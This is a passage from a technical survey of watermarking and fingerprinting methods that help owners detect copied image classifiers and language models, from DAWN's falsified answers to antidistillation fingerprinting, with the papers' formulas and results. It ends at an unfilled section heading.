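Two older methods watermark a copy without gradient redirection. In one, the owner picks some of the copier's queries as the secret inputs and answers them wrongly. In the other, the owner trains the watermark into the original model, so that a copy trained on its ordinary answers learns the watermark too.

### Wrong answers to a few of the copier's queries

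*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sits between a model and its customers. It falsifies fewer than one in 200 of the model's answers and passes on the rest unchanged. A copy trained on all the answers will memorise the false ones if it has enough weights. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the images that received false answers and counts how often the suspect gives the same ones.

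The choice of which answers to falsify has to look random to the copier, but it must come out the same way every time. Otherwise a copier could send each image twice and discard any that got two different answers. DAWN solves this with a keyed hash, a function that turns an image and a secret key into a number that nobody can predict without the key. For each query, the system works as follows:

1. It computes a 256-bit hash of the image.
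2. It reads the first 128 bits as a whole number. If the number is below *r* × 2¹²⁸, where *r* is the share of answers to falsify, the system falsifies this answer.
3. It uses the other 128 bits as the key for a shuffle, which deals out the highest probabilities among their classes in a new order.

With *r* at 0.001, the system falsifies about one answer in a thousand. If the bird photograph were among them, the true probabilities of 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for finch and 0.1 for gull might become 0.1 for sparrow, 0.7 for finch and 0.2 for gull. The customer would receive "finch" with the same 0.7 confidence that the true answer had.

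Changing a single pixel changes the whole hash, so the copier could also find false answers by sending several slightly altered versions of an image and seeing whether one answer stood out. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a coarse summary of the image. To make the summary, the system takes the values from a middle layer of the original model and replaces each with 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above its usual median. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 85% of the falsified inputs kept their false answers under small alterations. But the researchers did not use this summary in their other experiments, so the version of DAWN that produced the results below would have been vulnerable to this check.

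### What stops a network from memorising the false answers

A copier who knows about DAWN might try to train a network that learns the task but not the errors. Szyller and colleagues tested whether a smaller network, weight decay or dropout would do this. Weight decay penalises large weights, like the penalty on the values of an adversarial program. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Both discourage a network from memorising individual examples.

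The researchers gave the copier the entire training set, with true labels for all but 250 images. The table shows how many of the 250 false labels each network reproduced, followed by its accuracy on test images, at the point in training when that accuracy was highest. The dropout rate was 50%. For the three large networks, the dropout tests used a different design, DenseNet-121.

| Copied model | Plain training | Weight decay | Dropout |
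|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 98% / 97% | 99% / 94% | 9% / 53% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 95% / 89% | 17% / 71% | 98% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 92% / 79% | 32% / 72% | 25% / 77% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 70% / 98% | 87% / 92% | 98% / 93% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 99% / 90% | 100% / 89% | 97% / 88% |
| 256 kinds of object, large network | 93% / 73% | 69% / 68% | 22% / 49% |

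On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the large networks had far more weights than the task required, and neither technique removed the watermark. The main exception was the small CIFAR-10 network, where dropout reduced the share of false answers the copy reproduced from 92% to 25% and lowered its accuracy by only two points.

Szyller and colleagues reply that 25% of 250 inputs is still far above chance. That is true, but DAWN would normally plant many fewer than 250 false answers, and their own ownership test required a copy to reproduce more than half of them. Their stronger reply is that a copier needs spare images with correct labels to find the right settings and stopping point, and people who copy models usually do so because they lack such data.

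Szyller and colleagues also trained an even smaller digit network, with about 62,000 weights. Without weight decay, it learned neither the task nor the false answers and scored 11% on ordinary digits. With weight decay, it reached 96% on the digits and reproduced 98% of the false answers. The earlier failure was therefore probably due to the training rather than the network's size, so it gives little support to their conclusion that a network too small for the watermark is also too small to be useful.

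### DAWN against real copying

In the main experiments, the copier had only the answers a service would return. To copy the three small networks, it started from a few real images, generated artificial ones, and used only the top class from each answer. For the large networks, it followed the Knockoff Nets procedure with 100,000 ImageNet images and used the full probabilities.

| Original model | Copier's queries | False answers | Copy's accuracy without DAWN | Copy's accuracy with DAWN | False answers reproduced |
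|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 25,600 | 109 | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 25,520 | 47 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 160,000 | 109 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 100,000 | 47 | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% or 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 100,000 | 109 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 256 kinds of object, large network | 100,000 | 27 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

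For the large traffic-sign network, the paper reports 100% in its main results but 72.5% in two later tables that start from the same copy. Either figure would pass the test. The number of false answers depends on the number of classes, because an innocent model is less likely to match a false answer by chance with 256 classes than with ten.

A second round of copying removed the watermark. A copier can treat its first copy as a new service, query it with fresh images, and train a second model on the answers. The second model is not trained on the images with false answers, and those errors had little effect on the first copy's answers to other images. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the second copy reproduced 11.9% of the false answers, close to the 10% expected by chance, and its accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 88.4% for the first copy. For the 256 kinds of object, the second round lowered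 accuracy by only one point. Accuracy fell much further for copiers with few genuine images, for example from 71.1% to 49.1% on digits. DAWN therefore suits models that need images that are hard to obtain, such as medical scans, better than models that a copier can query with any pictures from the internet.

### What the false answers cost, and what the copier holds

DAWN cannot distinguish copiers from honest customers, so everyone receives false answers at the same rate, which ranged from 0.027% to 0.426% in the six experiments. For the large CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy drops from 94.7% to 94.6%, which few customers would notice. But these false answers are harder to anticipate than ordinary mistakes, which tend to happen on difficult images and often come with low confidence. A DAWN error can happen on the easiest image in the set, with high confidence, and repeating the query returns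 the same false answer. A shop that sorts product photographs could accept that, but a hospital probably could not.

The rate of false answers also has to rise if copiers work together, because spreading the queries over 35 accounts leaves each account with only a thirty-fifth of them. Szyller and colleagues calculate that the classifier of 256 objects could still identify every account while falsifying less than 1% of its answers.

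The other drawback is that the copier holds every watermark input, since they all came from its own queries. It does not know which ones they are, but it can recognise an ownership test when somebody submits images from its training set. An exact comparison with all the stored images takes less than a twentieth of a second. The owner can defeat this by adding noise to the images. With moderate noise, every copy still gave more than half of the false answers, although two gave only 51.4% and 51.6%. Searching 100,000 stored images for a near match took more than seven seconds, which Szyller and colleagues consider too slow for a working service. That estimate is for a search through full-sized images. The detector for adversarial reprogramming that Zheng and colleagues built compares short numerical summaries instead, and a copier could do the same.

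A copier could also look for the false answers before training. Szyller and colleagues tested a method that sorts training images by how a network's last hidden layer responds to them. It caught 26.8% of the watermark inputs while discarding 26.4% of the correctly labelled images, so it did no better than discarding images at random. More directly, the copier could train one model on half of the answers, use it to predict the other half, and drop every image where the prediction differs from the answer. A model that had never seen a particular false answer would rarely predict it, so this would probably remove most of the watermark, along with some good data.

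### Why copies lose an ordinary trigger set

An owner who trains the watermark into the original model keeps the secret inputs to itself and does not have to falsify individual answers, but the watermark is hard to get into the copy. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows this problem with a network small enough to check by hand.

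The task has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1. The right answer is class 1 if they add up to more than 1, and class 0 otherwise. The owner also wants a watermark: whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in normal use, the network should answer class 1. This network does both:

score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

Here R is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The network answers class 1 if the score is positive. For normal inputs, the score simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is positive exactly when the inputs sum to more than 1. When x₂ is −1, the second term becomes zero, the third becomes −1, and the score is x₁, which is positive, so the network gives the secret answer.

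Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on the network's answers to normal inputs, and its score came out as

score = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

The copy is almost the same as the original on normal inputs. When x₂ is −1, its score is at most −0.04, so it outputs class 0 and the watermark is lost, even though the copier did nothing to remove it. Many networks compute x₁ + x₂ − 1 on normal inputs and differ only on other inputs, and the copier's data doesn't favour the ones with the watermark.

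In a larger network, the watermark may not use the same units as the task. Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden units to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. Digits with the square activated fewer units than ordinary digits, and different ones. But a copy can lose the watermark even when the task and the watermark share units. In the two-input network, the unit that produces the secret answer, R(x₂ + 2), is active for every normal input, and the copy still lost the watermark.

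The example also implies that the watermark should survive if the copier's queries stray outside normal data. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *T2S*. They watermarked a CIFAR-10 classifier by stamping text on some of its training images and assigning those images a chosen class. When the copier sent ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the copy gave the chosen class for 1.2% of the stamped images. When the copier sent 20 million artificial images from a generator network, the copy did so for 84.8%.

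### Entangled watermarks

If a copier sends only normal images, the copy will pick up a watermark only if the original model's answers to those images depend on it. Jia and colleagues try to create this dependence by making the original model represent watermarked and normal images in the same way. The owner takes images of one class, such as the digit 1, adds a small pattern, and labels them as a different class, such as 9. The owner then trains the network to represent the altered 1s much like genuine 9s at every layer. A copy that learns to recognise 9s should then also learn to classify the altered 1s as 9s.

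The push comes from the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well a network keeps two groups of points apart. For *N* points, it is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σ_same e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_all e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

The points are a layer's responses to the images. The numerator sums over the other points in the same group as xᵢ, and the denominator sums over all points except xᵢ. The temperature *T* sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

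Suppose an altered 1 has just two neighbours, with *T* at 1. Another altered 1 lies at a squared distance of 1 and a genuine 9 at a squared distance of 4. Their contributions are 0.368 and 0.018, so the fraction is 0.95 and the loss for this point is 0.05. If the genuine 9 moves in to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. A high value therefore means that the groups are mixed. The owner subtracts the loss from the usual one, so that training increases the mixing:

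total loss = cross-entropy − κ × (sum of SNNL over the layers)

The constant κ sets how much accuracy the owner is willing to give up for a stronger watermark. The owner applies the extra term only to batches that combine watermarked images with images of the chosen class, and trains on ordinary batches in between.

Jia and colleagues compared entangled watermarks with ordinary ones, which they trained using cross-entropy alone. The copier knew the original model's design and sent it the owner's training images. The table gives the share of watermarked images that received the chosen class, minus the share for a model without a watermark.

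| Task | Ordinary watermark, copy | Entangled watermark, original | Entangled watermark, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

The improvement is large on the simpler tasks but doubtful on CIFAR-10, because results there varied between runs by about 12 points for the entangled watermark and 14 for the ordinary one. The CIFAR-10 figure is also low, mainly because the original model gave the chosen class only 25.7% of the time. The copy kept nearly three-quarters of that. Jia and colleagues found deeper networks harder to entangle and used images from an unrelated dataset as the secret inputs for those networks. Entangling lowered the original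 model's accuracy by 0.8 points on average and 3.3 points in the worst case.

The watermark was hard to remove from a copy if the copier didn't know what it was. Deleting the least active units reduced the watermark's success rate below 20% only after the copy had lost more than 40 points of accuracy. A copier who knew everything except the two classes could guess them and train the copy to keep the two groups apart. On Fashion-MNIST, a wrong guess reduced the success rate from 48.8% to 22.8%, and the right guess reduced it to 6.3%. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs, so trying them all would require training 90 models.

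### Rehearsing the theft

Entangling makes the watermark and the task look alike inside the original model and relies on a copy to inherit the resemblance. Mei and colleagues measure the inheritance directly. In T2S, short for "tuning to survive", the owner trains a simulated copy alongside the original and adjusts the original until the simulated copy shows the watermark:

1. The owner trains one model with a watermark, in the ordinary way, and one without. The model without a watermark becomes the simulated copy.
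2. The simulated copy takes a training step on the original's answers to normal images.
3. The owner measures the simulated copy's loss on the secret images and their chosen class.
4. The owner traces this loss back through the training step to the original's weights, and changes them so that the next step will teach more of the watermark. A second loss term keeps the original accurate on its normal task.

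Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the end of training. In symbols, with θ_S for the simulated copy's weights and θ_T for the original's, the owner needs

∂L/∂θ_T = ∂L/∂θ_S · ∂θ_S/∂θ_T

where *L* is the loss on the secret images. The last factor says how the copy's new weights depend on the model it learns from.

T2S is close to gradient redirection. If the simulated copy takes a small step, its loss on the secret images falls in proportion to *z* · step, where *z* is the target direction that Mazeika and colleagues use for a watermark. Both methods make that product large. Gradient redirection alters each answer separately, while T2S alters the model that produces the answers, so the owner does the work before any customer arrives and the service can then return the model's answers unchanged.

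The tests used ResNet-18 networks, with images from the original's training set as queries. For CIFAR-10, the owner placed a pattern with the features of trucks on 500 images and chose "frog" as their class. Mei and colleagues also retested earlier methods, including SSW, which uses a simulated copy to adjust the secret images and then trains the original on them. The table shows how often the copies gave the chosen class.

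| Watermark | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, winning class only | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, winning class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (text on images) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Entangled | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| SSW | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% |

In this retest, the entangled watermark worked perfectly in the original CIFAR-10 model but mostly did not transfer to the copy. It almost disappeared when the copier saw only the original model's top predicted class.

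The rehearsal accounts for nearly all of T2S's success. Without it, the same truck pattern produced the chosen class in 3.7% of cases on CIFAR-10. Adding the rehearsal raised the success rates of two other kinds of secret image from 52.3% to 94.5% and from 31.3% to 99.7%. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, and models without the watermark gave the chosen class for 0.3% of the secret images.

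T2S also worked when the real copy differed from the simulated one. Vision-transformer copies of the CIFAR-10 model gave the chosen class in 80.5% and 85.2% of cases. A second round of copying, which defeats DAWN, left the rate at 99.9%. Adding the correct labels to the original's answers when training a smaller network lowered the rate to 73.9%, with wide variation between runs. The method also needs a lot of memory, because the owner has to differentiate through a training step. ResNet-18 needed a manageable 4.9 gigabytes, but Mei and colleagues recommend T2S mainly for models of moderate size.

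These results bear on the 2022 watermark, which Mazeika and colleagues tested only with full access to the copied model. In T2S, as in HoneypotNet, the owner had no access to the copies, but they still learned the secret answer through steps chosen for a simulated copy. It is unknown whether small changes to individual answers would be enough, since T2S can change the whole model and uses 500 similar images with a single class.

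### Secret inputs made from the task's own images

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the secret inputs more like the task's ordinary inputs. The owner selects four classes that are spread widely across the model's internal representation, shrinks an image from each to a quarter of its size, and joins the four into one picture. The owner labels these pictures with the class that a model without a watermark is least likely to predict for them. For example, a secret input might combine images from four animal and vehicle classes and carry the label of a fifth.

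During training, an extra loss term pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. The owner then trains a simulated copy and keeps only pictures that the original and the simulated copy both assign to the chosen class but an unmarked model does not. Of these, the owner saves the 2,000 on which the simulated copy is most confident.

Copies made with the Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR-10 gave the chosen class for 98.8% of the secret pictures when trained on probabilities and 74.7% when trained on winning classes. Entangled watermarks scored 13.0% and 4.7% in the same tests. The pictures themselves seem to matter most, since the copy reached 82.3% without the extra loss term or the filter. Adding the loss term raised this to 94.6%, and adding the filter raised it to 98.8%.

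DeepTracer was more sensitive than T2S to the copy's design. When the copier sent CIFAR-10 images and used the owner's design, the rate was 83.5%. It fell to 51.7% with a ResNet-18 and to 42.3% with DenseNet-161, a much deeper network, although these copies were almost as accurate. DenseNet-161 reached 99.7% when the copier instead sent images from TinyImageNet, a varied collection of small photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied images help the copy learn the mixed features in the secret pictures. The owner had also trained its simulated copy on TinyImageNet, so the filter had tended to keep pictures that work with those queries.

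T2S and Neural Honeytrace likewise did better against copiers who used unfamiliar images than against those who used images like the owner's. Mei and colleagues suggest this is because the original model has learned the true classes so firmly on its own kind of data that they partly crowd out the watermark.

### A new kind of classifier with an old kind of watermark

In October 2026, *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* reported tests on hyperdimensional classifiers, which work quite differently from neural networks. Such a classifier turns each input into a list of about 10,000 numbers and combines the lists for each class into a prototype. It assigns a new input to the class with the most similar prototype. These classifiers need little energy, which makes them attractive for small devices.

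The owner trained each model on 50 secret inputs, either geometric patterns or random numbers, and assigned each input a random class. Two of the three hyperdimensional designs learned at least 47 of the 50 classes on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The third, which adds up its training examples, needed many more repetitions of the secret inputs.

All 48 copies trained on the models' winning classes failed the ownership test. They did no better than chance on the secret inputs, matching 2.7 to 9.3 of the 50 secret answers on average, although they agreed with the originals on 85% to 99% of normal inputs. When a thief instead took the model itself and continued training it, the two designs that had learned the watermark easily kept at least 42 matches. A watermark can thus survive further training of the stolen model without transferring to a copy trained on its outputs.

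The ordinary neural networks in the same tests failed too, so hyperdimensional computing was not the cause. The secret inputs had nothing in common with the copier's queries, as in the two-input example. Each also had its own random class, so the copier would have needed 50 separate pieces of information that the answers did not contain. In T2S, DeepTracer and entangled watermarks, all the secret inputs share one class, so the copy has to learn only one pattern. The owner also trains the original so that its normal answers reflect this pattern. Whether a trained-in watermark passes to a copy depends mainly on how much information about it is in the answers the copier collects, and much less on the type of model or the strength of the watermark in the original.

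### Comparison with gradient redirection

| | False answers (DAWN) | Watermark trained into the original | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the secret input | A keyed hash, from the copier's queries | The owner, who can design it freely | The owner, who used ordinary photographs in the 2022 tests |
| Who has it before the test | The owner and the copier, who does not know which inputs are secret | Only the owner | Only the owner |
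| What honest customers lose | The right answer to 0.03–0.43% of queries | Usually less than one point of accuracy, but up to 3.3 with entangling | Accurate probabilities on every query, and sometimes the right class |
| What the owner must know about the copier | Roughly how many queries it needs | Nothing specific, though a realistic simulated copy helps | Its weights in the 2022 tests, or a proxy model that behaves like it |
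| Evidence that copies show the watermark | Six original models and two copying methods | Several tasks, designs, query sets and copying methods | Average probabilities for three watermark pairs per setting, with full access to the copy |

On this evidence, an owner who is about to train a classifier should build the watermark in. T2S has the best results, but its own developers reported them, and neither they nor Yang and colleagues compared T2S with DeepTracer. That matters because entangled watermarks also looked promising in the first paper but did poorly on CIFAR-10 in two later ones.

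Building the watermark in has two drawbacks that the other methods can avoid. The owner has to retrain or fine-tune the model, whereas DAWN and gradient redirection alter the answers of a finished one. The watermark is also the same for every customer, so it can suggest that somebody copied the model but cannot identify the account responsible, and once the owner reveals the secret inputs in one dispute, every other copier can learn to block them. DAWN gives different sets of false answers to customers who send different queries. Gradient redirection could in principle give each customer a separate watermark pair, and the copier would not have the secret image, which it does have with DAWN, but Mazeika and colleagues did not test this.

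## Choosing a language model's words so that a student learns a hidden preference

A company that sells access to a language model can hide a watermark by influencing which words the model picks. This works even when the company returns only text, as is usual, and so can't hide the watermark in a list of probabilities.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary has at least 50,000 of them. At each step the model acts like a classifier with one class per token. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

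When a copier trains a student on this text, each token is a label with probability one. If *q_t* is the student's probability for token *t*, the training step is ∇ log q_t, one of the class directions that gradient redirection mixes. If the owner alters the probabilities it samples tokens from, the student's average step over many samples is a mixture of these directions in the altered proportions. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, point out that a classifier's copier receives every altered probability exactly, while a language model's student receives the alteration only on average. The owner of a language model therefore needs many tokens to have the same influence, though one long answer can supply hundreds.

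### Green words and red words

The starting point is a watermark for recognising machine-written text, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed without copied models in mind. In the version that matters here, the software does the following before it draws each token:

1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text and computes a hash, which sets the starting point of a random number generator.
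2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, applies the softmax and draws a token.

The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same lists, so anyone with the key can reconstruct them and count the green tokens in a text without access to the model. With γ at 0.5, about half the tokens in unmarked text should be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with δ at 2 and found an average of 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected in unmarked text. They detected 98.4% of the passages at a threshold that unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

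The watermark has little effect on predictable words. If δ is 2 and a red token has a probability of 0.99, it still has a probability of 0.93 after the boost to green tokens. If green and red tokens start with equal probability, the green ones end up with 88%. The watermark is therefore weak in computer code and familiar quotations, where the next token is often almost certain. An earlier, stricter version banned red tokens altogether, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

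A student trained on marked text learns a weaker preference for green tokens, so the same key can reveal copying. But the plain watermark boosts every green token equally, regardless of how much a student would learn from it. According to *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, owners often have to lower the quality of their model's text considerably before the student's preference is strong enough to detect.

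### Drawing tokens that harm a student

A way to account for the student's learning came from a defence that tries to make copies worse. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, wanted to protect reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. The owner trains or picks a proxy model and measures its loss ℓ on a set of problems. For every token the teacher might write next, the owner wants to know how much ℓ would rise if the proxy took one small training step on that token. Per unit of step size, the rise is

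Δ_t = ∇ log q_t · ∇ℓ

where *q_t* is now the proxy's probability for the token. The first gradient is the direction for learning the token, and the second is the direction that makes the proxy worse at the problems. Gradient redirection scores classes with the same inner product, using ∇ℓ as its target direction *z*. Savani and colleagues derived it independently of the 2022 paper, which they do not cite.

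Gradient redirection moves a fixed amount of probability to the class with the highest score, whereas Savani and colleagues add λΔ_t to the logarithm of each token's probability and then sample a token. The parameter λ therefore sets the strength of the defence, and a token with very low probability under the teacher usually remains unlikely.

Computing a separate gradient for each of 50,000 tokens would be far too slow. Instead, the owner calculates ∇ℓ once and stores two copies of the proxy, one with its weights moved slightly along ∇ℓ and the other with them moved slightly the opposite way. For each token, the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities, divided by the distance between their weights along ∇ℓ, approximates Δ_t. One forward pass through each copy gives the scores for the whole vocabulary. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubles the computation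 needed to write an answer.

The student in the main experiments was Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different model family than the proxy. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature instead, by enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same one point, did not lower the student's accuracy.

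That success depends on the copier training on the text unaltered. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) raised the student's accuracy significantly just by deleting repetitive passages before training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a weakness against copiers who train the student further by trial and reward after distillation.

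Ullah and Khojasteh took the method back to image classifiers, where it transferred poorly. Their CIFAR-10 classifier typically gave its top class a probability above 0.99999, so a small λ had almost no effect and a large one began to change the top class. With λ at 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the student lost 5.9 points of accuracy and the owner's model lost 12.2. They then limited λ separately for each image so that the top class never changed. With this limit, the student lost 17.4 points and the owner's model lost none, but a copier who used only the top class was unaffected. Language models usually spread their probability over more options, which gives the owner more room to choose.

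### From harm to a hidden preference

Nothing in the method requires the owner's goal to be harm. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* replaces the loss on test problems with the probability that the proxy's next token is green:

L = Σ q_t, summed over the green tokens

Δ_t = ∇ log q_t · ∇L

A token now gets a high score if training on it would make the proxy readier to write green tokens at this point in the text. The shortcut with two stored copies no longer works, because the green list changes with every token and ∇L changes with it. The researchers simplified the formula algebraically instead:

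1. Let *aᵢ* be the proxy's raw score for token *i*. Raising *aᵢ* changes *L* at the rate *rᵢ* = *qᵢ*(1[*i* in green] − *L*), where 1[*i* in green] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The rate is positive for green tokens and negative for red ones.
2. Training on token *t* pushes the raw scores in the direction *e_t* − *q*, where *e_t* has a 1 for token *t* and 0 everywhere else. This is the same "label minus prediction" that moved the sparrow score in the bird example.
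3. Training can change raw scores only by changing weights, and tokens share many of them. Let *K* be a table whose entry for tokens *i* and *j* is the inner product of the gradients of *aᵢ* and *aⱼ*. It records how far a step that raises one token's score also raises the other's. The full formula is then Δ_t = (*e_t* − *q*) · *Kr*.
4. The approximation treats *K* as a constant *c* times the identity matrix. In other words, raising one token's score leaves the others alone, and every score is equally easy to raise. This gives Δ_t ≈ *c*(*r_t* − *q* · *r*).
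5. The term *q* · *r* is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it, and the owner can absorb *c* into λ.

What remains is

score_t = q_t (1[t in green] − L)

The owner can calculate this from the proxy's probabilities alone, with one forward pass per token and no gradients.

The approximation is exact if training changes only a final linear layer of the proxy, because each token has its own weights in that layer, which no other token's score uses. Fine-tuning normally changes earlier layers too, so the scores of related words such as "sold" and "sells" probably rise together. The researchers defend the approximation in this case with the intuition that most directions in the space of raw scores should matter about equally.

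If the green list had only one token, the formula would give the same scores, up to the factor *L*, as the linear illustration of the 2022 watermark, with the green token in place of "ship". The query and the secret input would then be the same text.

### A four-token example

Suppose the text so far is "The shop" and only four tokens can follow. The proxy gives each token the same probability as the teacher does. The tokens "had" and "shipped" are green, so *L* is 0.35. The last two columns compare the plain watermark (δ = 1) with the fingerprint (λ = 3), both at a temperature of 1.

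| Token | List | Probability | Score | After the plain watermark | After the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sold | Red | 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.312 | 0.291 |
| had | Green | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| made | Red | 0.15 | −0.053 | 0.094 | 0.126 |
| shipped | Green | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

The score for "had", for instance, is 0.30 × (1 − 0.35). Both methods raise the total probability of green tokens from 0.35 to nearly 0.6. The plain watermark does this partly by making the unlikely word "shipped" 70% more likely. The fingerprint hardly changes the probability of "shipped" and mainly moves probability from "sold" to "had", which were both already plausible.

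The difference grows with the strength of the mark. The experiments included a plain watermark with δ at 7, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 1,100. If the teacher gives a red token a probability of 99.9% and green tokens share the rest, the watermark makes the green tokens together more likely than the red one, and the model will often write something absurd. Under the fingerprint with λ at 256, a single green token with the remaining 0.1% would rise to only about 0.2%. But λ at 256 can still have a large effect. If the proxy gives one green token a probability of 10% and one red token the other 90%, the teacher will write the green token almost every time.

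### Testing a suspect

To test a suspect model, the owner has the teacher write answers to a set of prompts and cuts each answer off at many different points. The fingerprint uses the last two tokens to choose the green list, so the owner keeps only one of these unfinished texts for each pair of final tokens. Each remaining text then has its own independent list.

If the owner can read the suspect's weights, it calculates the probability that the suspect's next token is green after each text. Otherwise it asks for one token per text and records whether the token is green. In both cases *g* is the average over all *n* texts. If the suspect's behaviour has nothing to do with the secret key, each result has an expected value of γ, and an average of many independent results should stay close to it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often such an average strays far from its expected value,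 gives

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the suspect picks green tokens 52% of the time over 10,000 texts. The exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.02², or −8, and *p* is about 0.0003. With only 1,000 texts, the same preference would give a *p* of 0.45, which is no evidence of a watermark. The formula is conservative. If one token is sampled per text, the usual normal approximation gives a *p* of about 0.00003 for the 10,000 texts.

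Ten thousand single-token queries cost little, but the suspect model has to continue a half-written answer, which not every service permits. Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek lets customers supply the beginning of a response, while Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Without this option, an owner could still count green tokens in the suspect model's complete answers, but would have less control over which pairs of tokens to test.

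### How well students learned the preference

The experiments covered three kinds of text. For each, the student was either the same model as the proxy or a Llama model of similar size.

| Task | Prompts | Teacher | Proxy | Other student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 7,473 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| OASST1, conversation | 8,192 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
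| MBPP, short programs | 674 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |

The students learned from the teacher's marked answers through LoRA, which keeps a model's own weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The main tests used new answers to the same prompts, so the test texts were related to the students' training data.

On all three tasks, the fingerprint gave smaller p-values than the plain watermark at the same text quality. In one comparison on GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, *p* was 0.01 for the fingerprint and 0.09 for the plain watermark. That is a clear improvement, but a false alarm rate of up to 1% is still high for accusing someone of copying.

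When the owner tested the student on the exact text it had trained on, both methods gave much stronger signals, but the fingerprint's advantage was less consistent. On GSM8K, the fingerprint did better than the other method when the student was the same model as the proxy, and about equally well when the student was the Llama model. On MBPP, the two methods performed similarly.

Using the same prompts for training and testing probably made the preference easier to detect, even when the answers were new. The hash produces an unrelated green list for each pair of preceding tokens, so a student can't work out which tokens are green after a pair it has never seen. New answers to the same arithmetic problems will repeat many pairs from the training text. An owner who tested a suspect model with unrelated prompts would probably find a weaker preference.

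How the student trained also made a large difference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* gives average results over ten students for each method, using strong marks and one sampled token per text. Converted from logarithms, the typical p-values are:

| Student's training on GSM8K | Plain watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one pass through the data | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| All weights, one pass | 0.75 | 0.15 |
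| All weights, three passes | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The fingerprint did better in every row, but only the students that went through the data three times gave very strong evidence. Results also varied a lot between students. The first fingerprint figure is uncertain by roughly a factor of three in each direction.

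### False alarms and missed copies

To measure errors directly, the researchers trained 100 students on fingerprinted GSM8K answers, 100 on answers with the plain watermark and 100 on unmarked answers. They used weaker marks than before, which left the teacher 67% accurate with the fingerprint and 66% accurate with the plain watermark. The hardest test used the Llama student, one sampled token per text and answers the student had not trained on. At a threshold that flagged none of the 100 unmarked students, the owner caught 55% of the fingerprinted students and 24% of those with the plain watermark.

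The unmarked students had also learned from the same teacher, so the test must have detected the key rather than the teacher's general style. In every setting, the share of unmarked students with a p-value below a given threshold was no higher than that threshold, as the theory requires. But a hundred students are too few to check this for very small thresholds, because even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

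### What the mark costs the teacher

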